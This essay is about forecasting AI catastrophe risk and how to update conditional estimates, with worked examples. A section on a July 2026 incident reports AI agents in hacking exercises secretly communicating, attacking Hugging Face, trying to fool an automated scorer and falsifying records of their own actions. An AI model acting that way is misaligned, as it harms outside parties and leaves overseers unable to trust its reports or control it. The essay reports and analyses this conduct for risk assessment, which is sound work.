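Like the medians from the 2022 tournament, a group's averages can fail these checks even when every member passes. The superforecasters gave administrative disempowerment an average chance of 16% and an average relative risk of 13.4, but one person who gave it 16% could have a relative risk of at most 6.25. They gave mass deaths followed by an ineffectual response an average chance of 6%, which would limit one person's relative risk to about 17, but their average relative risk was 23.

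Averaging the relative risks is a problem for administrative disempowerment because the extreme forecaster's value of 100 gets an eighth of the weight, even though that forecaster thought the event would almost certainly not happen.

A better method is to average joint probabilities. Multiplying a person's P(C) by their P(U|C) gives their probability that the threshold is reached and extinction happens. The group's average of these products, divided by its average P(C), is the group's P(U|C). The same calculation with "not C" in place of C gives the group's P(U|not C). The two results, weighted by the group's average P(C) and P(not C), always average to its mean P(U).

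To see how much the method matters, suppose the other seven superforecasters, who gave the event an 18% chance on average, had all made identical forecasts and didn't update. Since the average P(U) was 0.25%, each of them would have a P(U) of about 0.27%.

| | Chance of threshold | P(doom) now | P(doom) if reached | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme forecaster | 0.5% | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
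| Each of the other seven | 18% | 0.27% | 0.27% | 1 |
| Group, averaging the futures | 16% | 0.25% | 0.31% | 1.2 |

Weighting each person's P(U|C) by the probability they gave to reaching the threshold lowers the relative risk from 13.4 to about 1.2. If the threshold is reached, the people who thought it fairly likely will have forecast it better than the person who gave it 0.5%, so their estimates should count for more. The extreme view might still be right, so it is worth reporting separately, but it shouldn't determine the group's number.

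For their conditional tree, McCaslin and colleagues averaged the chances of the scenarios and the P(doom) in each scenario separately, then calculated the overall P(U) from those averages. The tree is internally consistent, but its overall P(U) needn't match the average of the members' own estimates. In the example above, this method would give the group a P(U) of 0.44%, although its members average 0.25%. The real tree's starting P(U) of 0.94% is probably also higher than its members' average, because only two of the seven superforecasters had raised their estimates since the earlier survey, and those increases could have brought the average to about 0.8% at most.

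Averaging the futures still lets people with a high P(doom) dominate, since someone at 20% counts for more than a hundred people at 0.1%. A group that doesn't want this can instead take the geometric mean of its members' probabilities for each of the four combinations of threshold and extinction, then rescale the four results to add up to 100%. Taking geometric means of P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) separately would bring back the earlier problem.

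### Rewarding good forecasts when nobody could collect

Forecasting tournaments encourage honesty by scoring people against what happens. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster normally minimizes her expected score by giving her true probability. But if the event is human extinction and she is scored only in futures where people survive, the outcome is always 0, so she does best by answering 0% whatever she believes.

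Betting has the same flaw. A bet that pays out after human extinction is worthless even to someone who is sure extinction is coming. A worried person can instead take money now and promise to repay more if humanity survives, but over a period this long, interest rates matter more than her P(doom). At 3% interest, $100 borrowed in 2026 grows to about $890 by the end of 2100. If the borrower thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will be left to repay, she should be willing to promise about $990. Raising the interest rate from 3% to 3.15% would have the same effect.

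Karger and colleagues propose a solution called reciprocal scoring. Organizers randomly divide forecasters with excellent records into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Organizers can score these predictions within days, even on a question about 2100. The method also works for questions that have no factual answer, such as which thresholds are most informative. Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters to predict both what will happen and what the other team will say. They report that skill at one has been correlated with skill at the other, at least over short periods.

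The idea depends on each team expecting the other to be careful. If the other team will study the evidence and give its best guess, the easiest way to predict its answer is to study the same evidence. But the teams would also score well if everybody agreed to answer 1%, or if everybody guessed the first number that came to mind. Karger and colleagues want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. Randomly assigning people to teams that can't communicate should help prevent collusion.

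Rules against collusion can't correct a mistake that both teams make independently. If a forecaster has good reasons for a P(doom) of 10% but knows that the other team will say 0.1%, reciprocal scoring rewards her for answering 0.1%. This is a serious worry for AI, because top forecasters may share a bias. Alexander reports that they have underestimated AI progress every year. Earlier in the summer of 2026, he says, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, that year. Some of the experts he consulted saw a real weakness in the usual methods. Others thought the underestimates might amount to one large mistake, since AI abilities tend to advance together. In either case, a team that predicted the consensus perfectly would have repeated the error.

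Karger and colleagues accept that reciprocal scores are imperfect substitutes, and would trust them only when they reduce random variation or bias, or help predict things that can be checked. For conditional estimates, this suggests using reciprocal scores for P(U|C) and ordinary scores for P(C), since whether C happened can be checked at the deadline.

### Forecasting smaller losses

Tim Harford pointed out in the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that the usual test of a forecaster, setting a deadline and waiting, isn't much use when the prediction is that everyone will die. But people can observe smaller losses, which might provide evidence about the larger risks. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which FRI launched that month, applies this idea by having AI models estimate the chance of harm at a series of levels, up to the death of a tenth of humanity.

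The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the procedure. Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. FRI uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, and takes their median. The first published forecasts, from September 10, 2026, appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

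| More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause, AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Because of AI, AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Because of AI, expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The models gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than FRI's human experts, but their estimates also varied. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

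The lower levels are more useful for choosing thresholds. They cover human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks, and harm from misaligned AI. Several could be reached within a few years, so forecasts about them can build a track record, unlike forecasts of extinction. A good track record would still be only partial evidence about forecasts of the highest level, because whatever might prevent an AI incident from killing everyone may never be tested in a smaller one.

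Each level can be reached through deaths, illness or economic damage, and AIRO treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. A cyberattack that shut down payment systems for a few weeks could therefore reach the same level as a pandemic that killed 100,000 people. The two events would probably have very different effects on someone's P(doom), though equating them may be reasonable for comparing harms. A forecaster who uses one of these levels as a threshold should specify the kind of harm as well as the amount.

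AIRO also collects conditional forecasts. The models predict the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead, and their median for March 10, 2027, was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the group's estimate of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise an estimate of 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the same factor held for the whole upper half of possible scores, the models would have to multiply their estimates by 0.58 for the lower half to keep their overall estimate unchanged.

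These conditional numbers are probably the least reliable part of AIRO. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's main forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But about a year before Alexander wrote his post, the institute tested AI models on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to for Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement, but thought the models were still worse at conditional forecasts than the best humans.

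## Updating when the threshold is reached

Suppose independent evaluators announce that an AI system can copy itself to new machines and avoid shutdown. The forecaster in the running example said beforehand that this would raise her P(doom) from 10% to 20%, so moving to 20% is a good default. She picked that number before she knew whether the threshold would be reached, when she had less reason to protect her old opinion. If she stays at 10%, she is implying that her 20% was wrong. She may be right, but she should be able to explain what was wrong with it.

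When a forecaster learns that AI has reached the threshold, she also learns when and how it happened and how people reacted. These details can justify a P(doom) different from her conditional forecast.

### Early arrivals, technicalities and reactions

Her 20% is an average over all the ways in which AI could reach the threshold by the end of 2030. Suppose she divides the 300 futures that reach it like this:

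| How AI reaches the threshold | Futures | Ending in extinction | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, in a fair test | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Between 2028 and 2030, in a fair test | 180 | 30 | 16.7% |
| On a technicality | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All of these | 300 | 60 | 20% |

After an early finding, her estimate should be 40%, because the finding suggests that AI is advancing quickly and leaves people less time to make it safe. After a finding in 2029, it should be only 16.7%. This is slightly lower than she planned because the planned figure included the possibility of an early finding, which she can now rule out.

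The threshold might be reached on a technicality, such as the testers giving the model the passwords. The answer to the question as worded is then yes, but in this example the forecaster has learned nothing about extinction. She should stay at 10% and keep watching for the ability she was worried about.

Almost every real event has some odd feature, so if she doesn't want to change her mind, she can usually find a reason to treat the event as a special case. The table limits how often she can do this, because the three estimates have to average out to 20%. If she moves less than planned in some cases, she has to move more than planned in others. When she meets an unforeseen detail, it helps to imagine the opposite. If help from the testers is a reason to go below 20%, success without any help should have been a reason to go above it. If she wouldn't have gone above it, she is probably making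 an excuse.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that companies and governments would respond well to the finding, and that her P(doom) would be 12% if they did and 28% if they didn't. On the day of the announcement, her estimate should be 20%, the average of the two. She should move to 12% only once she sees that they have responded well, not on the assumption that they will, because the 20% already includes that chance.

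### A biology test that AI passed years early

The clearest real case so far is a survey about epidemics by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), summarized in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their answers would change if large language models (LLMs) gained various abilities.

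One of these was an ability to match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The experts' medians were:

| Assumption | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
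| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, and didn't know that a researcher at SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, was already running the test on AI systems. SecureBio released its results in April 2025 and, working with FRI, found that OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top virologists.

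TIME's headline said experts predicted that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The experts had given that estimate only for a situation they thought was years away, so TIME applied the simple rule by treating their conditional forecast as their current one. Whether the experts should have raised their own estimate to 1.5% depends on what else they learned.

The early date is less of a reason to go above 1.5% here than it was to raise the estimate in the running example, because the Forecasting Research Institute had already built an early date into the question. According to its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the estimates were conditional on the tests taking place in the first quarter of 2026. So the 1.5% already described a world in which AI had advanced much faster than most of the experts expected. The real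 result came about a year earlier still, which would justify only slightly more worry.

Experts' surprise that the threshold was reached also affects how far they should update. If an expert's P(doom) was 0.3% and she said it would rise to 1.5% once the threshold was reached, she can't consistently have given the threshold more than a 20% chance, because P(C) is at most P(U)/P(U|C). Suppose she now decides that a well-informed person would have given it 80%. Then she can't keep both of her old numbers, since 80% of 1.5% is already 1.2%. Either her 0.3% was far too low, or reaching the threshold means less than she thought. She should go to 1.5% if she had simply been underrating AI, but stop somewhere below that if she concludes that the threshold was easier to reach than it looked.

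One reason to doubt the 1.5% is that the experts' median was higher for AI doing well on a test than for AI actually enabling half of non-experts to make influenza virus, though the second sounds much more dangerous. An expert could defend this order by arguing, for instance, that good advice on experiments would help skilled people make something worse than influenza. But these are medians from a few dozen people, and I suspect many of them had not compared the two scenarios closely.

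The 0.4% shows that the experts thought safeguards could remove most of the extra risk in the influenza scenario, but it isn't an estimate of the risk after AI passes the virology test. The safeguards were demanding: AI models would have to be closed and protected against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and companies that make DNA would be legally required to screen their customers and orders. An expert who planned to raise her forecast to 1.5% could reasonably raise it less if companies and governments had adopted more of these measures than she had assumed.

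#### Whether the experts revised

FRI told TIME in 2025 that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether they had become as worried as they said they would. It does not seem to have published the results. The nearest substitute is a later FRI survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

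This group's median estimate of the risk for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first group's estimate before any news about the virology test. FRI started work on the survey in August 2025 at the earliest, months after o3's result, and the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which if anything should have raised the estimate. So there is no sign here of a fivefold increase. This is only weak evidence that people failed to update as planned, because FRI doesn't report how many of the first group took part. Some of the second group may also never have heard of the virology test, or may have thought that new safeguards offset the danger.

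The later survey concerned a different kind of evidence, a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site had run with 153 novices. They spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other could also use LLMs from mid-2025, including some without their usual safeguards. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

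FRI surveyed the forecasters again three months later, and 65 of the 77 answered. Once they knew the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, as one would expect. Another 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen each other's answers and three more months of news, so the nine who raised their estimates had not necessarily made a mistake, and the fall in the median can't be attributed entirely to the trial.

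Parry and colleagues note that people changed their minds much more about whether novices could make a virus than about whether there would be an outbreak. That makes sense, since an outbreak also needs someone who wants to cause it, and many outbreaks could start without a novice or an AI.

Someone who planned to go to 1.5% after the virology test should take the trial into account too. Suppose she thought there was a 50% chance that a model able to pass the test would also be a real help in the laboratory. She would put the yearly risk at 2.7% if it was and 0.3% if it wasn't, which average to 1.5%. The trial then lowers her estimate of the chance of real help to 25%, so her new figure is 0.25 × 2.7% + 0.75 × 0.3% = 0.9%. That is well below the 1.5% she planned but three times her old estimate, which seems about right for one trial of beginners using models that are now out of date.

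The forecasters also said how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median would be 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. So this group would need a result that large in a real laboratory to become nearly as worried as the first group said it would be after a test of troubleshooting. Their median forecast was that only 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

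### The 2026 agent incident and three thresholds

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a series of hacking exercises, intending to keep the agents separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Many agents had exercises that were impossible. They seem to have been mostly trying to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

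METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove private information from the report, though METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR did not check the claims in the report that OpenAI itself published.

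Three of the thresholds from FRI's studies seem relevant. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the rules for "deceptive AI" and "power-seeking" years before the incident. The deceptive AI threshold needs any one of these to happen by 2030:

- A system from one of the top three AI labs does something its designers didn't intend. The company, a government or an independent regulator investigates, and reports that the system "acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers or deployers".
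- Such a system does something unintended that causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plan from people or deceiving them about it.
- A top lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, misrepresented its goals on purpose, or did something equivalent.

Under these rules, deception includes concealment and can be passive. Only one of the three routes to the threshold requires any damage, so the threshold is lower than its usual short description as a costly incident suggests. A lab could satisfy the third route by reporting a deceptive answer that a model gave in a routine safety test.

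The power-seeking threshold has a deadline of 2050. It requires developers to try "to disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation", voluntarily or because a regulator makes them. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop, and it must first have done at least one of the following without being told to:

- taken over a large amount of computing power
- opened or taken control of a bank account or crypto wallet
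- tried to manipulate people into acting for it
- broken into the controls of infrastructure or a factory
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons
- spread itself, or got around attempts to restrain it
- engaged in hacking

The third is the METR threshold from the adversarial collaboration. It requires a finding that AI can "autonomously replicate, acquire resources, and avoid shutdown" (Rosenberg et al.).

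#### What the incident satisfies

The incident very probably meets the threshold for deceptive AI, at least in spirit. The agents did something OpenAI hadn't intended, OpenAI investigated, and METR found agents falsifying their own records. A strict judge could still object that METR is neither the company nor a regulator, so its findings might not count unless OpenAI's own report contains something similar. The judge could also object that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than a person. I don't find this second objection very persuasive, because a developer uses a scorer to find out what its systems did, and people might also read the falsified records. The $10,000 route is less clear, because nobody has convened the panel it requires and the rules don't specify whether the cost of an investigation counts as damage. METR's investigation alone used about $400,000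 of computing credits.

For the power-seeking question, the behavior condition is easy to judge. An attack by about 700 agents on an outside company is hacking by any normal definition, and the models almost certainly cost more than $5 million. But the question also requires a particular response from the developer, which is harder to establish. Many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and METR doesn't know why so many stopped then. Even if OpenAI stopped them on purpose, ending a run leaves the model intact, so the answer depends on whether "an AI system" means the model or its running copies. A temporary pause in training or use wouldn't clearly count either. On a strict reading, the threshold may therefore not have been reached, even though the event looks like the kind of danger the question was written to cover.

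The METR threshold is the furthest from being met. METR wrote the report about an attack, and didn't conclude that AI can copy itself, gather resources and survive attempts to shut it down. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, giving her own view in an essay that same month, expected that the best agents would *probably* be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. This suggests she didn't think they could do it yet.

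As of early October 2026, neither FRI nor anyone else appears to have formally resolved any of the three questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggested surveying their participants again as the questions resolve, starting in 2030. If the deceptive AI threshold has already been met, it would be better to survey them now, while they can still separate this incident from later events.

#### An event that moves the threshold closer

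A forecaster who is waiting for the METR threshold shouldn't ignore the incident just because it doesn't count. Suppose the forecaster in the running example thinks it makes self-copying by 2030 more likely, and raises P(C) from 30% to 60%. If the incident tells her nothing else about extinction, her two conditional estimates stay where they were, and her P(doom) becomes:

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5.7% = 14.3%

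So she makes a little under half of the planned update before AI has reached the threshold. If she thinks the incident also shows that developers are careless, or that AI systems will work together against instructions, she should raise the conditional estimates as well.

Such details can matter more than the event itself. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) explains that she already knew about the attack when the investigation began, but had imagined a few agents breaking out separately to steal the answers to their exercises. She instead found hundreds of agents cooperating on long projects, some of them risking failure at their own exercises to get information for the others. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

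If someone had asked her beforehand for P(doom) given that "AI agents hack an outside company", she would have based her answer on the milder version, so it would have been unreasonable to hold her to that estimate.

One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do so. If so, the incident is weaker evidence that AI systems will develop lasting goals of their own, but this doesn't fully explain why agents would give up their own chances to help others. Another reader asked why OpenAI had not run the exercises on machines with no outside connection. If the problem was poor isolation, the incident is better evidence of how one company contained its agents than of what agents in general will do. That offers little reassurance to someone who expects companies to go on making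 mistakes.

Cotra's 50% also describes how the incident felt, and it doesn't translate into a probability. A forecaster impressed by the incident would still need a likelihood ratio. If she thinks agents of this kind would have done something similar in nearly every future, safe or not, she should hardly change her estimate.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The incident bears on several thresholds, so a forecaster could easily count it more than once. In the survey by McCaslin and colleagues, the superforecasters' average relative risk was 3.2 for deceptive AI and 2.4 for power-seeking. Someone who decided that the July 2026 incident met both thresholds, and multiplied the two figures, would raise her P(doom) nearly eightfold because of a single event.

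Suppose the forecaster in the running example has one threshold for deception and one for hacking, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and a single incident meets both. The deception raises her estimate to 20%. She should then update on the hacking using its likelihood ratio *given the deception*. Perhaps 90% of deceptive incidents like this one would also involve hacking in futures that end in extinction, compared with 80% in other futures. That ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which raises her estimate to 22%. She would reach 36% if she treated the deception and the hacking as independent pieces of evidence, which they aren't.

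Forecasters could also count the same evidence twice with the epidemic survey. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts about thirteen AI abilities, and several of these each raised the median forecast from 0.3% to about 1.5% a year, a factor of five. FRI thinks AI has probably reached another of the thirteen by doing well on long questions about biological threats. If that ability also had a factor of five, an expert who applied both factors would go from 0.3% to 7.5% a year. But a model that is good at one kind of biology question is likely to be good at the other, so the second result adds little evidence to the first. It is safer to list the events that have happened and update once on each than to update separately on every threshold that has been reached.

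A forecaster can also count a threshold twice by treating her planned update as a multiplier. The forecaster in the running example planned to go from 10% to 20%, so she may remember the finding as "doubling" her estimate. If she went to 14.3% after the July incident and METR then announces the finding, doubling would take her to 28.6%. But she already made part of the update when she decided that the finding was likely. Unless something else has changed, she should still go to 20%.

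Often, though, something else will have changed, and then 20% is the wrong estimate. Suppose that before the finding she had dropped from 10% to 5% because of a breakthrough in AI safety unrelated to whether AI could copy itself. Going to 20% would ignore that breakthrough. She should instead apply the original likelihood ratio of 2.25 to her new odds, which gives about 10.6%. It therefore helps to record why an estimate moved. If it moved because the threshold became more likely, she has already made part of the planned update, but if the reason was unrelated, she still has the whole update to make.

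The experts who rated the deceptive AI threshold already thought it more likely than not to be reached, and on average said that reaching it would raise their P(doom) by only about a tenth. An expert whose worry rises by much more than that when the threshold is reached has either learned something from the details or forgotten that she already expected it.

How much an estimate should change also depends on the period it covers. Imagine an expert who was sure that AI would match the virologists at the start of 2031, and who thinks this permanently raises the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. She learns that AI has done it five years early. Her estimate for 2028 rises fivefold. But her probability of at least one such epidemic between 2026 and 2100 rises only from about 66% to 68%, because she had already counted the higher risk in 70 of those 75 years.

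## Updating when the deadline passes and nothing has happened

Most alarming thresholds will probably not be reached by their deadlines. The forecaster in the running example gave hers a 70% chance of not being reached, and she already knows that her P(doom) should be 5.7% if it isn't. Many people never name a threshold. If they say that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2100, and it hasn't done so by 2040, they should lower their estimates too. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the 10% they had assigned to the years before 2040.

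### The rule for a quiet period

Of 1,000 futures, suppose 100 end in extinction by 2100, and a fifth of those extinctions come before 2040. If people reach 2040 unharmed, they can rule out 20 of the 1,000 futures. That leaves 980, of which 80 still end in extinction, so the estimate drops to 80/980, or 8.2%. In general, if p is the total probability and F is the share of it that was due before the date, the new estimate is:

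p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

The numerator is the probability that a catastrophe is still to come, and the denominator is the total probability of all the futures that remain possible. The rule is simpler in odds, because a period without a catastrophe multiplies the odds by 1 − F. The table shows the result for several starting estimates.

| Share of the risk that was due (F) | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
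|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 8.2% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% | 82% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 23% | 73% |

A low estimate falls by nearly the whole share F, but a very high one hardly changes. If Yampolskiy means his 99.99% literally and expected half of that risk to come by some date, passing the date safely would halve his odds of catastrophe but lower his estimate only to 99.98%. He would need about 13 such halvings to reach an even chance.

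Two people who both start at 10% can have very different estimates after the deadline passes. If one expected 70% of the risk to fall before 2040 and the other expected 20%, the first had forecast a 7% chance of extinction by then and the second a 2% chance. If 2040 arrives without a catastrophe, the first should drop to 3.2% and the second only to 8.2%. Somebody who accepted Hubinger's figure of 10% for the next decade, and put the total risk to 2100 at 15%, should be at 5.6% in 2036 if nothing has happened.

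People who expect the danger late in the century should revise their estimates much less. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the experts' median forecasts of an AI catastrophe were 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. If one person held all three views, reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would lower her 12% only to 11.7%. Reaching 2050 without one would lower it to 7.4%.

A forecaster who reaches 2040 and still says 10% has in effect moved her probability of catastrophe before 2040 to later years. This can be legitimate if she has learned that AI is developing more slowly than she expected, but not if it arrived on time and did no harm. The rule also treats being alive to make the observation as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers dispute.

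### Why next year can look riskier

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, derived the same rule for a person looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that her assistant put it in her desk, and if he did, it is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. She opens them one at a time.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
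|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer makes it less likely that the letter is in any of the drawers, but more likely that it is in the next one, because fewer drawers remain.

Falk and her co-authors gave problems like this to 61 university and high-school students. Each student answered one question about the desk and one about a bus that might have stopped running for the night. In one they estimated the overall chance of success, and in the other the chance at the next step. Thirty-five students realized that the overall chance falls and 27 that the next-step chance rises, but only 12 got both right. None of the students who had to give numbers got a full set correct.

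In two thirds of their answers, the students kept one of the probabilities fixed. Some stuck to the starting figure, like the student who wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each unopened drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 points for every empty one, which gives 70%, 40% and 10% after one, four and seven drawers. All the students had taken some statistics, and Falk and colleagues suspect that they overapplied the lesson that a fair coin's past tosses reveal nothing about the next one. Unlike past tosses, empty drawers are evidence about where the letter is.

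When a deadline passes without a catastrophe, a forecaster with a low P(doom) makes a larger error by leaving her estimate unchanged than by simply subtracting the risk she had assigned to that period. If she started at 10% and expected half of that risk to fall before the deadline, her estimate should now be 5.3%. Subtracting gives 5%, which is close enough, while staying at 10% is nearly twice the correct figure. For a forecaster who started at 90% and also expected half of the risk by the deadline, subtracting is the worse mistake, since it gives 45% when the correct figure is 82%.

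The researchers also tried a version of the desk with ten drawers. The letter was certainly in one of them, but two were locked. This is the same problem, with the locked drawers representing the 20%, and a third of a new group of 54 students solved it. In another group of 109, 44% got the overall chance right and 67% got the next-step chance right. Both groups then tried the bus problem, and no student solved it. Falk and colleagues think this may be because a bus timetable has no obvious equivalent of the locked drawers.

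For P(doom), the 900 futures that don't end in extinction correspond to the locked drawers, because all of them remain possible however many years pass without extinction. The students who had just understood the desk problem couldn't apply the idea to the bus problem, so forecasters are probably safer writing out the futures each time than relying on intuition.

In the running example, suppose the 30% chance of reaching the threshold is spread evenly over the five years from 2026 through 2030, and the danger is the same whichever year the threshold is reached.

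| Quiet years so far | Chance of reaching the threshold by the deadline | Chance in the next year | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 25.5% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 0% | | 5.7% |

Her P(doom) should drift down by a little under a point a year, rather than drop from 10% to 5.7% on the last day of 2030. Meanwhile, each January she should think it slightly more likely that AI will reach the threshold that year. She can be more worried about the coming year and less worried overall without contradicting herself.

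The next-step chance rises only because the number of drawers is limited. Falk and colleagues also consider a forgetful searcher who may open the same drawer twice. Both chances fall with each of her failures, because the number of places left to look never shrinks. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can follow the same pattern, since nobody knows how many years of research it will take.

### When AI is late and when it arrives harmlessly

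So far, the forecaster has observed only that nobody has died. In practice she will also know whether advanced AI exists. Suppose that any extinction follows immediately after advanced AI arrives, and that half of her risk falls before 2040. She could have reached her 10% in at least two ways, and what she should think in 2040 depends on which she used:

| What she knows in 2040 | AI certain to arrive by 2100, with a 10% chance of extinction | AI 50% likely to arrive by 2100, with a 20% chance of extinction if it does |
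|---|---|---|
| Only that nobody has died | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Advanced AI has not arrived | 10% | 6.7% |
| Advanced AI arrived and did no harm | 0% | 0% |

The simple rule's 5.3% is an average of the two cases shown below it. Once she knows which case she is in, she should use the figure for that case instead.

If the forecaster was certain that advanced AI would arrive by 2100, its failure to arrive by 2040 gives her no reason to lower her estimate. Falk and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six busts contains a pearl. He stays sure however many empty busts he smashes, and expects to find the pearl sooner among those that remain. The forecaster can likewise move the whole risk to the years after 2040. If she thought AI was only 50% likely to arrive by 2100, its lateness makes arrival by that date less likely, so her estimate falls to 6.7%.

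The zeros in the last row are too optimistic, because they assume that only the first advanced system can be dangerous. If others will follow, a harmless arrival is evidence about how dangerous they will be. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance that alignment is hard, in which case an advanced system has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. She gives a 70% chance that alignment is easy, in which case the risk is 2%. Then 1,000 arrivals divide as follows:

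| | Arrivals | Catastrophe | No harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Alignment is easy | 700 | 14 | 686 |
| Total | 1,000 | 194 | 806 |

Before any system arrives, she puts the risk from the first one at 19.4%. If it arrives and does no harm, she is in one of the 806 futures in the last column, and alignment is hard in only 120 of those, or 14.9%. Her estimate of the risk from a comparable later system is therefore 0.149 × 60% + 0.851 × 2% = 10.6%. A second harmless arrival would lower it to 5.9%. If the first system is late, she has learned nothing about whether alignment is hard, and the risk when it comes is still 19.4%.

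The fall to 10.6% assumes that, if alignment is hard, each system has an independent 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. If every system would behave well until the same opportunity arose, the first one's good behavior is much weaker evidence about the second. The figure also assumes that the two systems are comparable, since a much more capable system may be dangerous in ways the first was not.

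The risk can still be lower after a missed deadline if people use the extra time to make AI safer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He calls these numbers very uncertain. If they are right, a ten-year delay would lower the risk from 50% to about 40%. The reduction would come from the research, so a forecaster should check that it happened before she lowers her estimate. If she had already assumed that a late system would be safer, as in the earlier example with a 12% risk after an early arrival and 3.8% after a late one, she should switch to her estimate for a late arrival.

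### Counting exposure by capability

Years without a catastrophe are better evidence that a danger is small if the danger builds up with time. McAleese uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which accumulate for as long as people remain exposed to them, and step risks, which are concentrated around a particular event. An asteroid strike is a state risk, so each century without a large one is some evidence that such asteroids are rare. People sometimes argue that the danger from AI must be small because chatbots have been in wide use for years without killing large numbers of people. But if the danger from superintelligence comes mostly when someone builds one, those years aren't a test of it.

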